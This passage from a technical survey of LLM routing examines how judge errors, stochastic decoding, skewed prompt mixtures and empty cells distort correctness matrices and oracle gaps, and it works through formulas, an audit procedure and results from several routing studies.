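The judge's scores understated the larger model's advantage by almost half on MMLU and overstated it on MedQA. Garg and Sagtani attribute the MedQA result to the judge giving full marks to confident medical prose with the wrong answer letter. The MMLU result is harder to interpret because the letter-match figures leave out responses with no letter, and the judge may have marked responses down for being truncated. Counting responses with no letter as wrong still gives the 31B model 77.7%, which is 19 points above the judge's figure.

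Garg and Sagtani also conclude that the judge missed many MedQA prompts that no model could solve. They estimate that these make up about 16.7% of the prompts, compared with 3.0% under the judge's labels. But 16.7% is the share that 31B got wrong. The other three models may have solved some of those prompts, so the true share could be much lower.

A judge biased for or against a model shifts that model's scores across judged benchmarks, but not on benchmarks with a fixed answer key. The best check is to run the judge on prompts that have a key and compare its labels with the key-based labels separately for each model. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh on one model and too lenient on another.

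### How wrong labels mislead a predictor

Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that are truly correct. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that get a 1, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that get a 0. The correct responses contribute $(1-b)p$ to the observed success rate and the wrong ones contribute $a(1-p)$, so the observed rate is

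$$q=(1-b)p+a(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)p.$$

If two models have the same error rates, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$q_A-q_B=(1-a-b)(p_A-p_B).$$

The order of the models stays the same as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Suppose A truly succeeds 80% of the time and B 75%, with $a=0.05$ and $b=0.10$ for both. Their observed rates are 73% and 68.75%, so A still leads, though by less. At $a+b=1$ every model gets the same observed rate, and above 1 the order reverses, but only a very bad scorer would reach that point.

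Unequal error rates can reverse the order much more easily. Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes on B's responses but marks a tenth of A's correct answers wrong, perhaps because A formats them differently. A's observed rate is then $0.9\times 80\%=72\%$, which is below B's 75%. Marking one in 16 of A's correct answers wrong would produce a tie. With false positives alone, the scorer would have to accept a fifth of B's wrong answers to produce one. When models are usually right, false negatives therefore change observed accuracy more than false positives at the same rate.

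A predictor trained on these labels learns to predict 72% accuracy for A and 75% for B, and more training data only reinforces these estimates. The router then picks B and loses five points of real accuracy. The test labels usually contain the same errors, so switching from A to B appears to gain three points on the test.

Equal error rates preserve the ranking but distort the probabilities. With $a=b=0.1$, a true probability of 95% becomes 86%, and one of 5% becomes 14%. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, saw a similar effect when they randomly changed some of the training labels of a small message classifier. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 12.3 points below with 20% of the labels changed.

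They also found that systematic errors reduced accuracy more than random ones. Changing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect on accuracy, and changing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. When they changed 20% of the labels but always replaced the right category with the one most easily confused with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run on a different kind of task, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Extraction and judge errors are often systematic too, because they tend to recur for the same model on the same kind of prompt.

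### An audit procedure

Nobody can re-read millions of cells, so an audit has to start where errors are most likely. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, a check of 72 calls chosen to cover passes and failures for every system found no wrong verdicts, while a search through 116 suspected errors found 44 wrong verdicts, 43 of them false failures.

1. **Separate the technical failures.** Flag empty responses, error codes, responses that hit the token limit and responses with no readable answer, then count them by model and task family. Repeat the failed calls, and rerun truncated responses with a higher limit unless the limit is part of the intended settings.

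2. **Re-read the most suspicious cells.** Start with rows where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Next come rows where the strongest models have zeros and weak ones have ones, followed by families where one model does far worse than its other results suggest.

3. **Measure the error rates on a random sample.** The suspicious cells can't provide these rates because they were chosen for being suspicious. For each model, draw perhaps 100 zeros and 100 ones at random and check them by hand. In the example above, about 29 of A's 100 zeros would turn out to be correct responses, and none of B's. A's corrected success rate is then $0.72+0.28\times0.29\approx0.80$. With 100 zeros, the sampling error in that estimate is about 2.5 points either way, which is enough to show that 72% is too low.

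4. **Rescore if the error rates differ between models.** A second scorer is worthwhile when the difference in error rates could change which model leads. It should score every stored response, including those that already have a 1, so that it can catch false positives too.

5. **Repair or drop the faulty prompts.** If the key is wrong but the question is sound, correct the key and rescore the row. If the question is ambiguous, accept every defensible answer or rewrite it. Drop the prompt when experts can't agree on a fair repair, and drop it for every model at once.

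A second scorer can show whether an error matters, but not always which model is best. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), ten scoring rules applied to the same 14 models ranked five different models first. The top two were never more than 8 prompts apart out of 294. When the margin is that small, researchers reporting a router's gain should state which scoring rule they used.

Human checks also have limits. In the physics audit, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) asked pairs of people to compare responses with the reference answers, without showing them the automatic scores. Both people reached the same definite verdict on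 26 of 30 responses to GSM8K, but on only 11 of 30 responses to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The automatic scores matched all of these shared verdicts, but this is little evidence of their accuracy on the other 19 GPQA-Diamond responses. This kind of check also can't find a wrong reference answer, because it assumes the reference answers are correct.

If every model fails a prompt, that is a reason to inspect it, but not to drop it. In the ten-prompt example, removing prompt 10, which no model solved, would raise the oracle's score from 90% to 100% and model A's from 70% to 78% without improving any response. A predictor also needs such prompts to learn when every model is likely to fail.

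Dropping questions selectively can also inflate a particular model's score. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Part of that rise may come from how they selected questions, because they reviewed only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in an earlier run and so kept flawed questions that it had passed. They avoided this problem on CMT-Benchmark by reviewing all 50 questions, repairing 29 and dropping one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose, from 61% to 87%.

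### What relabelling can repair

A builder who kept the raw responses can correct keys, improve extraction, replace a judge or change a threshold. If only the zeros and ones survive, the builder can still adjust a model's average, provided that someone has measured the error rates for that model and kind of prompt. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p=\frac{q-a}{1-a-b},$$

which turns A's 72% back into 80%. It can't show which of A's zeros are wrong, so it doesn't repair the individual cells that a kNN predictor would average.

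Relabelling also can't recover text that a model never generated. Truncated responses and failed calls need new runs, and a prompt whose wording has changed needs a new run on every model in the pool. If a provider has withdrawn a model, that model's cells for those prompts have to stay empty.

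## What a single recorded answer says about a model's chance of success

Most correctness matrices hold one response per cell. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a prompt on one try and fail it on the next, even with the same settings and an error-free scorer. A label of 1 therefore shows that a model can solve a prompt, but not how often it would.

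The label is a single draw that comes out as 1 with the success probability, $p$, and as 0 otherwise. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, a second draw will probably match the first. How often $p$ is that close to 0 or 1 depends on the model. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 30 responses from each of three models to all 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Llama-3.3-70B was right all 30 times on 260 problems, wrong all 30 times on 45, and inconsistent on the other 195. Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, was inconsistent on only 65, so a single label is a better guide to Nano than to Llama.

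### One label and a hundred labels

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For a single label it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when $p=0.5$. Averaging the labels of $n$ similar prompts shrinks it to at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

That bound is 0.05 for 100 prompts and 0.22 for the five neighbours of a small kNN predictor. It still holds when the prompts have different values of $p$, because a prompt drawn at random from a group has label 1 with probability equal to the group's average $p$. This is why a matrix with one response per cell can train a predictor.

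But the group average may not match the model's chance of success on any single prompt. Suppose a model always solves half of the 100 prompts and never solves the rest. Its average is 0.5, which is also what we'd expect if it had an even chance on every prompt, and we can't tell the two cases apart from one label per prompt. We could with ten responses per prompt, because the model would get either all ten or none right on each prompt in the first case, and usually about five in the second.

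One label is weak evidence about $p$, the model's chance of success on that prompt. If every value of $p$ was equally plausible beforehand, a single success leaves a 95% interval from 16% to 99%. After 15 successes in 30 responses to the same prompt, the interval is about 33% to 67%.

Single labels are also good enough to measure a router's accuracy, since that is an average. The router picks a model without seeing the label, so lucky and unlucky responses cancel out. On 5,000 test prompts, the standard error from randomness in the responses is at most 0.7 percentage points.

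### High accuracy with unreliable prompts

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked at how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four close variants. They collected six responses per prompt and used them to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct responses. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ responses right, the chance that $k$ of them picked at random are all right is

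$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With five right out of six, the chance is 83% for one response but only 33% for four.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the 16-response test. The drop would be larger if failures were spread evenly, since a model with $p=0.97$ on every prompt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The failures must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, which is encouraging for a correctness predictor because it can only learn to anticipate failures that recur. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so models are probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions.

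### Why the oracle counts luck

Suppose two models each have $p=0.5$ on a prompt and their responses are independent. They fail together 25% of the time, so the oracle counts the prompt as solved 75% of the time. A router has to choose before either model answers, so it has a 50% chance whichever model it picks, and the oracle's extra 25 points come from seeing the labels before choosing.

For prompt $i$, let $p_{i,m}$ be the success probability of model $m$. The one-model ceiling is the best that any choice made in advance can achieve:

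$$R_i=\max_m p_{i,m}.$$

The hindsight union is the chance that at least one model succeeds when each answers once. If the responses are independent, it is

$$U_i=1-\prod_m(1-p_{i,m}).$$

Chen (2026) calls the difference $U_i-R_i$ the premium in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, later retitled *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*. The premium is the chance that the best model fails and some other model succeeds. It is zero when the best model never fails or when every other model always fails. For example, in a pool with success probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0, the ceiling and the union are both 50%, so the premium is zero.

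The premium can be very large when many weak models attempt a hard prompt. If ten independent models each succeed with probability $p=0.1$, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but a router that picks one model can't do better than 10%.

Lucky answers can inflate published oracle gaps. In LLMRouterBench, the oracle scores about 20 points more than the best routers. On test prompts that no more than three models got right, the leading routers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time. Chen points out that lucky answers have the most influence on these prompts. If 20 models each had $p=0.1$ on a prompt, two would get it right on average, and it would look as if a good router should have picked one of them. LLMRouterBench stores only one response per model-prompt pair, so we can't tell from its labels how many of these prompts were answered correctly by luck.

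Calling one model several times can match the gain from calling several different models. If the best model for a prompt has success probability $p^*$, calling it $K$ times gives at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p^*)^K$. This is at least as high as the probability of getting a correct answer from $K$ independent models called once each. In Chen's study of reasoning models, three responses from Nano contained a correct answer about 98% of the time, almost exactly as often as one response from each of the three models. In both cases, the system would still need a way to recognise the correct answer.

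### How correlation changes the union

The probability that at least one model succeeds depends on each model's success probability and on whether the models succeed on the same occasions. The table shows three possibilities for two models with $p=0.5$ on the same prompt.

| Successes of A and B | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
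| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Never together | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The one-model ceiling is 50% in every row. In general, the union can range from the largest $p$ to the sum of all the $p$ values, capped at 100%.

The correlation here is between responses to one fixed prompt. Models also tend to succeed on the same prompts because some prompts are easy, but the separate $p$ values for each prompt already account for that. The formula is therefore only correct if it is applied to each prompt before averaging. If two models both always solve the same half of a benchmark and never solve the rest, putting their average scores of 50% into the formula would give a union of 75%, but the true figure is 50%.

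Assuming that responses are independent is reasonable when each has its own random seed, as in Chen's study of reasoning models. Reusing seeds or stored responses could make that assumption false.

### Measured ceilings and premiums

In the July study, Chen used 30 responses per cell from 11 open models, including Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The November study used three larger or newer models: Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Nemotron Super 49B v1.5. The unions in the table assume independent responses.

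| Benchmark and pool | Best single model | One-model ceiling | Hindsight union | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 11 models | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.37 points |
| MATH-500, 11 models | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.54 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, 11 models | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.10 points |
| MATH-500, 3 models | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 0.59 points |

The premium accounts for 12% of the distance from the best single model to the union on GSM8K, 14% on GPQA-Diamond, and 41% on MATH-500 with 11 models. With the three newer models, it accounts for 32% of a much smaller distance. The error in a one-response oracle gap for the best single model can therefore be small or nearly half the gap, depending on the benchmark and the pool of models.

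Routing may be unable to capture much of the 32-point gap between the best single model and the ceiling on GPQA-Diamond. Each question has four answer options, so if 11 models guessed independently and each always repeated its own guess, at least one would be consistently right on 96% of the questions. Repeated responses remove luck that changes from one try to the next, but not a lucky guess that a model makes every time. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the broader point that an oracle gap shows that different models have correct answers, but not that any rule could find the right model before they answer.

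On MATH-500, Chen also tried a simple router, a kNN predictor that compared the words in each problem. Chen trained it on 300 problems and tested it on 100. It scored 79.7%, while the model that had done best in training scored 80.0% and the one-model ceiling on those 100 problems was 85.0%. This is one small test of a basic method, but it shows that a router can gain nothing even when the ceiling leaves room for improvement.

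Keeping one response per cell also makes the oracle unstable. In the November study, the three-model oracle ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 responses Chen kept. For Llama-3.3-70B and Super, it ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, although the ceiling for that pair was only 0.58 points above the better model. More prompts would narrow these ranges but wouldn't remove the premium.

### Even 30 responses can inflate the ceiling

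A study has to calculate the ceiling from estimated probabilities, and taking the highest of several estimates favours those that are too high by chance. For two models with $p=0.5$, the true ceiling is 50%, but the estimated ceiling averages 75% with one response from each model, 69% with two, and about 55% with 30. The estimated union, by contrast, averages the correct 75% if the responses are independent.

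An estimated premium is therefore too small on average. With one response per cell, it is always zero, because every estimated probability is 0 or 1, which makes the maximum equal the union. Existing one-response matrices can't be used to measure the premium. In the July study, the estimate for MATH-500 rose from 1.1 points with two responses per cell to 3.0 with ten and 3.5 with 30.

### What a majority label measures

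Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked their oracle by collecting ten responses from each of their nine models to each of the 5,000 test prompts in Nine-by-30k. They then used the majority result as each model's result on each prompt. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 0.827 to 0.817, which narrowed the gap between it and their best router from 14.3 points to 13.3. They concluded that noise in single labels wasn't the main reason for the gap.

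However, a majority-label oracle counts a prompt as fully solved if any model is right more than half the time, and as unsolved otherwise, so its score isn't the one-model ceiling. The table shows the results for two independent models with equal success probabilities, assuming enough responses to make the majority certain.

| Success probability of each model | One-response oracle | Majority-label oracle | One-model ceiling |
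|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 100% | 90% |

Majority voting can raise or lower the oracle's score, and the two effects can cancel across a benchmark. If 80% of the prompts are like the 0.6 row and 20% are like the 0.4 row, the one-response oracle and the majority-label oracle both score 80%, although no router could score above 56%.

The one-point drop on Nine-by-30k therefore doesn't estimate the premium, but it does show that on about 82% of prompts, at least one model was usually right. On its own, this is compatible with an average ceiling anywhere from about 41% to 91%. The real figure is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, since it can't be below the accuracy of the best single model, and strong models tend to be consistent on many prompts. A better estimate would use the ten responses to find the highest success rate among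 the nine models on each prompt, then average those rates over all the prompts.

The comparison is also slightly mismatched. The 0.827 figure matches an oracle that keeps partial scores, while a majority vote needs yes-or-no labels. Lu, Zhang and colleagues kept the router's original accuracy of 0.684 as a fixed reference instead of rescoring the router with the majority labels.

### Chance differences between near-identical models

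In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) report a much less optimistic result for models trained almost identically. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They then collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 test problems.

Coverage is the share of problems on which a version's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 10%, a version covers a problem if at least two of its 16 responses are right. Picking the best version for each problem in hindsight gave 11.3 percentage points more coverage than using the best single version for all of them.

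To find out how much of the gap was due to chance, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the 80 correctness labels for each problem, randomly split them into five groups of 16, and recomputed the gap. They did this 2,000 times. The random groups had an average gap of 9.6 points, 85% of the original, even though no group could have a real advantage on any problem.

Picking the best version for each problem using eight responses and scoring it on the other eight reduced the gap to 2.0 points. With 64 new responses per version, the original method gave a gap of 5.8 points, of which chance reproduced 4.7.

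The tests don't rule out a small real advantage. In simulations, they detected a true gap of about five points only half the time with 16 responses, and 90% of the time with 64.

### Do differences between pools explain the disagreement?

How much of the gap chance can reproduce depends on the pool of models. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared light and heavy training for two versions trained on different datasets, using the same 424 test problems and keeping the threshold at 10%. After light training, the gap was 4.5 points and chance reproduced 4.1. After heavier training, the gap was 5.4 points and chance reproduced only 3.2. The heavily trained versions had specialized, each doing better on its own dataset.

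Even then, none of the tested routers beat the better specialist at the 10% threshold. At the 70% threshold, a router that sent each problem to the version trained on that problem's dataset gained 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4.0.

The premium also depends on which models are in the pool. Chen calculated it for all 2,047 possible pools of the 11 models. On MATH-500, the largest premium was 6.9 points, from a pool of five models, almost twice the premium for the full pool. Adding a model never lowers the union, but it can lower the premium by raising the ceiling more than the union. For example, if a model that is always right joins two models with $p=0.5$, the premium drops from 25 points to zero.

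This probably explains part of the fall from 3.54 points in July to 0.59 in November, because the two reasoning models left few problems where the best model was likely to fail. It may not explain all of it, because Chen also changed the temperature and the length limit. In the November study, where those settings stayed fixed, the premium ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 points across the possible pools of two or three models.

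The nine models in Nine-by-30k may also have more lasting differences than five versions of one model, since they come from several developers and range from a small Gemma model to DeepSeek-V3.2. But differences between the pools can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies measured different things. Chen's premium is the part of the union above the one-model ceiling. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether the estimated ceiling is really above the best single model, using a measure that gives full credit for a success rate of 10%. Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of oracle, neither of which is the ceiling. Their findings can all be correct, and 1 point in one study can't be compared with 85% in another.

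For a pool of clearly different models, the measurements suggest that a one-response oracle gap is an overestimate but still reflects some stable differences between the models. For versions of one model trained in nearly the same way, it's safer to assume the gap is mostly chance until repeated responses show otherwise.

### More prompts or more responses

With a fixed budget, a builder can collect one response to many prompts or several responses to fewer prompts. The better choice depends on how the labels will be used.

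Take the simplest aim, estimating a model's average success rate on one kind of prompt. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of $p$ between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures the randomness within prompts. With $N$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right).$$

Repeating a prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. Suppose both variances are 0.12 and the builder can collect 3,000 responses per model. One response to each of 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.9 points. Ten responses to each of 300 prompts give 2.1 points, and 30 responses to each of 100 prompts give 3.5.

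The same reasoning favours training a predictor on more prompts with one response each. The extra prompts give a kNN predictor closer neighbours and cover more kinds of request.

That assumes new prompts are free, as they are when they come from a public benchmark. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one response from every model in the pool costs $c_r$ in total, the best number of responses per prompt is about

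$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Li and colleagues paid an average of 1.7 cents per label. At that price, one response from each of 13 flagship models costs about 22 cents. If an expert charges $2 to write and check a prompt and the two variances are equal, $k$ is about 3. A builder who can't get more than a few hundred private prompts should also spend the rest of the budget on repeats.

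Measuring the one-model ceiling or a model's consistency on particular prompts requires repeated responses. Ten responses give a standard error of up to 0.16 for each cell, and 30 give up to 0.09. It is practical to collect one response to each training prompt and repeated responses to a random sample of test prompts. For example, 20 responses to each of 300 test prompts add 6,000 responses per model, about a quarter of the 23,027 needed to cover the training prompts in Nine-by-30k once. The sample should be random because choosing prompts on which the models disagreed would exaggerate the premium.

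The builder can then estimate the ceiling in two ways. The first is to take the highest success rate among the models using all 20 responses, which on average equals or exceeds the true ceiling. The second is to pick the best model using ten responses and score it on the other ten, which on average equals or falls below the true ceiling. If the two estimates are close, 20 responses are probably enough.

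Running reasoning models repeatedly can take far longer than the number of responses suggests. In Chen's November study, only 31 of 45,000 responses reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, most of them by repeating the same text, but the last 11 of Llama-3.3-70B's 15,000 requests took more than half of its running time. Chen had planned to include a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, but stopped it after three hours because the remaining 10,400 or so requests would have taken several more days. A small trial with the intended length limit gives a better estimate of running time than the typical response length does, although a trial of a few hundred responses could still miss failures this rare.

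## Prompts and models that the labels do not cover

A correctness matrix covers only the prompts and models that its builder chose and managed to run. Once a router is in use, people send it requests unlike any in the matrix, and developers release models that have no column. Some cells may also be empty. Cleaning the existing labels or collecting them again doesn't fill these gaps.

### How benchmarks skew the mixture of prompts

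Most dataset builders take their prompts from public benchmarks, so the mixture depends on how large those benchmarks are rather than on what people ask. Lu, Zhang and colleagues drew 38% of the 31,027 prompts in Nine-by-30k from three sources: SearchQA (trivia), MLQA (reading comprehension in several languages) and Social IQa (everyday social situations). Only 2.5% of the prompts are mathematics and 0.4% are coding (121 prompts). Nine-by-300k has about ten times as many coding prompts, but their share is still 0.4%.

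The wrong model can look best when the mix of prompts in the evaluation data differs from the mix in real use. Suppose model A answers 50% of coding prompts and 80% of other prompts correctly, while model B answers 70% of coding prompts and 75% of other prompts correctly. If coding prompts make up 0.4% of the evaluation data, A leads by 79.9% to 75.0%. If they make up 30% of real requests, B leads in real use by 73.5% to 71%.

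A builder who knows the real mixture of requests can correct the averages by weighting each family's accuracy by its expected share. But weighting doesn't make the accuracy estimate for any family more precise. A test set of 5,000 prompts with Nine-by-30k's mixture has about 20 coding prompts, so the standard error of a model's coding accuracy is up to 0.11. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of requests that are missing from the matrix.

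The builder can find requests that the labels do not cover by taking a few hundred real requests and reading their nearest neighbours in the matrix. If the closest match to a request for a contract summary is a trivia question, a kNN predictor will estimate success on the summary from the models' record on trivia.

### Languages, conversations and agent tasks

About 20% of Nine-by-30k's prompts come from three multilingual sets, MLQA, XQuAD and TyDi QA. All three test reading comprehension, so they can show which models read Hindi well but not which ones can follow a coding request written in Hindi. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) narrowed the range of languages further by removing the Chinese prompts from RouterBench before training its router.

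*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* reports finding no routing results broken down by language in RouterBench, RouterEval, LLMRouterBench or the five benchmarks that Lu, Zhang and colleagues used. Its author, Janghoon Lee, therefore had 14 models answer 98 questions twice, each in Korean, English and Hindi. An answer counted as right only if it was right both times. On 29 of the 294 prompts, the best single model failed but another model succeeded. Picking one model for each task type in hindsight recovered 21 of the 29, and picking one for each combination of task type and language recovered only two more.

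Language mattered little in that experiment, but each combination had only 14 prompts. Six of the seven task types used machine translations from English, with the code, numbers and function definitions left in English. Requests that Korean or Hindi speakers wrote themselves might show larger differences between the models.

Long conversations are even rarer. The closest examples in Nine-by-30k are the 4% of prompts from CoQA and QuAC, where each question follows earlier ones about the same passage. RouterBench has 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Real conversations are hard to fit into a matrix because every turn depends on the replies before it. If all the models continue the same transcript, most of them are continuing replies they didn't write, but if each continues its own, they are no longer answering the same prompt.

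Of the matrices described so far, LLMRouterBench's flagship matrix has the best coverage of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It includes software repairs and tool-use conversations. Nine-by-30k has no agent benchmark. Lee's matrix has 42 prompts where the model should call a tool and 42 where it should not, but each tests a single step. A label for a full agent run also depends on the tools, the step limit and the software environment, so the record has to include those as settings.

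### Generating the missing prompts

A builder with no suitable prompts can ask a language model to write some. *Task-Aware LLM Routing* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) started from short descriptions of six domains. GPT-4.1 expanded these to ten domains, divided them into 103 subcategories, and split those by difficulty into 447 task types. It wrote 40 questions with answers for each type, 17,880 in all, while a filter discarded any that were too similar to earlier ones. Every model in the pool still had to answer the questions, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged the responses.

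Liu and colleagues tested the resulting router on real prompts from four benchmarks, choosing among six Qwen3 models. They measured utility, a weighted score minus a weighted cost, under three sets of weights. The fixed rule in the table ignores the prompt and uses the smallest model when the weights favor cost, a mid-sized one when they are balanced, and the largest when they favor performance.

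| Method | Cost first | Balanced | Performance first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.022 | 0.181 | 0.289 | 0.491 |
| Router trained on generated prompts | 0.036 | 0.181 | 0.311 | 0.527 |
| Router trained on real prompts from the same benchmarks | 0.052 | 0.197 | 0.343 | 0.593 |

Training the router on generated prompts gave about a third of the improvement that real prompts did, and mainly reduced cost. In the performance-first setting, the router trained on generated prompts scored 0.432, compared with 0.438 for the largest model, at a little over half the cost. The router trained on real prompts beat the largest model, scoring 0.448.

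Generated questions can come with wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues didn't check all of theirs. According to *Routing with Generated Data* (2026), a model that writes the questions must be able to answer them correctly, and its questions must produce large enough differences in performance across the pool of models. The paper also proposes CASCAL, a router that ignores the generated answers and estimates correctness from the agreement between models. With questions from a weak generator, CASCAL was 4.6 points more accurate than the best router that relied on the generated answers.

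### When every model gets the same label

When every model in a pool answers a prompt correctly, or every model fails, all routers get the same score on it. In the data behind *LLM Router*, all the models in the frontier pool are correct on 24% of prompts and all fail on 14.2%, so routers' scores can differ on only about 62% of prompts. A router that beats the best single model by three points overall must beat it by almost five points on those prompts. These shares may be slightly off, because the paper lists an oracle accuracy of 89.3% for this pool, while an all-fail share of 14.2% would allow only 85.8%.

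Rows where every model is correct are still useful when models differ in price, because a router could send those prompts to the cheapest model without losing accuracy. These rows make up 6% of the small pool and 53% of the mixed pool, which combines expensive and cheap models.

Estimating success probabilities requires training data that includes the prompts every model fails. Suppose that in a group of 100 similar prompts, the best model is right on 45 and every model fails on 40. If the builder drops those 40, the best model's success rate in the training data rises from 45% to 75% (45 of 60). A system that passes a request to a person when the estimate is below 60% would then answer all requests like these itself and get 55% of them wrong.

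Agrawal and Gupta dropped the all-fail rows from RouterBench, along with the Chinese prompts and some very small categories. The set shrank from 36,497 prompts to 34,623, and the oracle's score became 100% on seven of the ten remaining benchmarks. If all the removed prompts were all-fail rows, and the test set lost the same share, their router's accuracy of 84.3% would have been 80.0% on the full set, and GPT-4's 81.2% would have been 77.0%, so the router's lead would hardly change. But the router also takes cost into account, and it had no all-fail prompts from which to learn that the cheapest model is the best choice when every model will fail.

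When a benchmark is saturated, meaning that most models have nearly solved it, almost every prompt is one that all the models answer correctly. Two models that each score 97% can disagree on at most 6% of the prompts. Labelling errors also make up a larger share of the few recorded failures. If a model is truly right 99% of the time and the scorer rejects 2% of its correct answers, the recorded failure rate is about 3%, and two-thirds of those failures are scoring errors. A predictor trained on them would mostly learn which correct answers the scorer rejects.

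The builder should keep rows where every model succeeds or every model fails, even if those rows are useless for the current pool. Adding a small, cheap model can create disagreement on a prompt that all the current models get right, and adding a stronger model can do the same on a prompt they all fail.

### Cells that nobody ran

Labels missing at random do little harm, for example when the builder ran each model on a random half of the prompts. Each model's average is still unbiased but has a larger standard error.

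More often, cells are empty because someone chose which models to run on which prompts. For example, the two LLMRouterBench matrices have different sets of prompts because Li and colleagues matched the difficulty to the models. *LLM Router* reports that the matrices have only 2,434 prompts in common, too few to train a router for a pool that includes models from both. It runs nine models on 14,469 prompts instead.

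If two models have labels for different prompts, comparing their averages can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a small model is right on 90% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and a large model is right on 95% and 60%. The small model has labels for 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and the large model has labels for 100 easy prompts and 900 hard ones. The small model then averages 83% and the large model 63.5%, although the large model is better on both kinds of prompt.

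If both models have labels in every family, the builder can avoid this error by comparing them within each family. That isn't enough if the choice of what to run or publish depended on the results. Let $Y$ be a label and let $R$ be 1 if its cell is filled and 0 if it is empty. For any one model,

$$\text{average of filled cells}-\text{true average}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)}{P(R=1)}.$$

The covariance is zero when a cell's chance of being filled does not depend on its label. If a model is right 60% of the time, and its developer publishes 80% of its successes but only 40% of its failures, the published cells show a success rate of 75%. Publishing more cells in the same way would not change that rate.

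The logs of a working router have a similar problem, because they hold a label only for the model the router picked for each prompt. If the router sends its hardest prompts to model A, A's record will look worse than that of a model that gets easy ones. Sending a small random share of prompts to every model gives the builder an unbiased sample to compare with the logs.

Even technical failures may not be random. In Lee's experiment, three of the 8,232 calls still failed after repeated attempts, and all three were on the same Korean coding prompt. If failures were random, the chance of all three falling on one prompt would be about one in 86,000. Three missing values hardly affect the findings, but a larger study could lose many of its hardest prompts this way.

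### Adding a model with UniRoute

A newly released model has an empty column. Running it on every prompt in the matrix would fill the column, but this can be expensive if the pool changes often. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe each model by its error rates on groups of similar prompts, which need far fewer labels. Moslem and Kelleher call the method UniRoute. It has four steps:

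1. Compute embeddings for a large set of prompts, which need no labels, and use K-means to divide them into $K$ clusters. K-means gives each cluster a centre and assigns every prompt to the nearest centre.
2. Assign each prompt in a small set with known answers to one of these clusters.
3. Run the new model on the small set and record its error rate in each cluster. These $K$ numbers are the model's description.
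4. When a request arrives, find its cluster and pick the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate in that cluster}+\lambda\times\text{cost},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the user cares about cost.

Suppose the small set has 200 prompts, spread evenly over ten clusters. A new model D gets 4 of the 20 prompts wrong in a coding cluster and 11 of 20 in a trivia cluster, so its error rates are 0.20 and 0.55. Model A's error rates on the same clusters are 0.35 and 0.40. If cost doesn't matter, the router sends coding requests to D and trivia to A. Now suppose D costs 3 cents per call, A costs 1 cent, and the router adds $\lambda = 0.1$ to a model's error rate for each cent spent. The totals for coding are then 0.50 for D and 0.45 for A, so A gets the coding requests as well.

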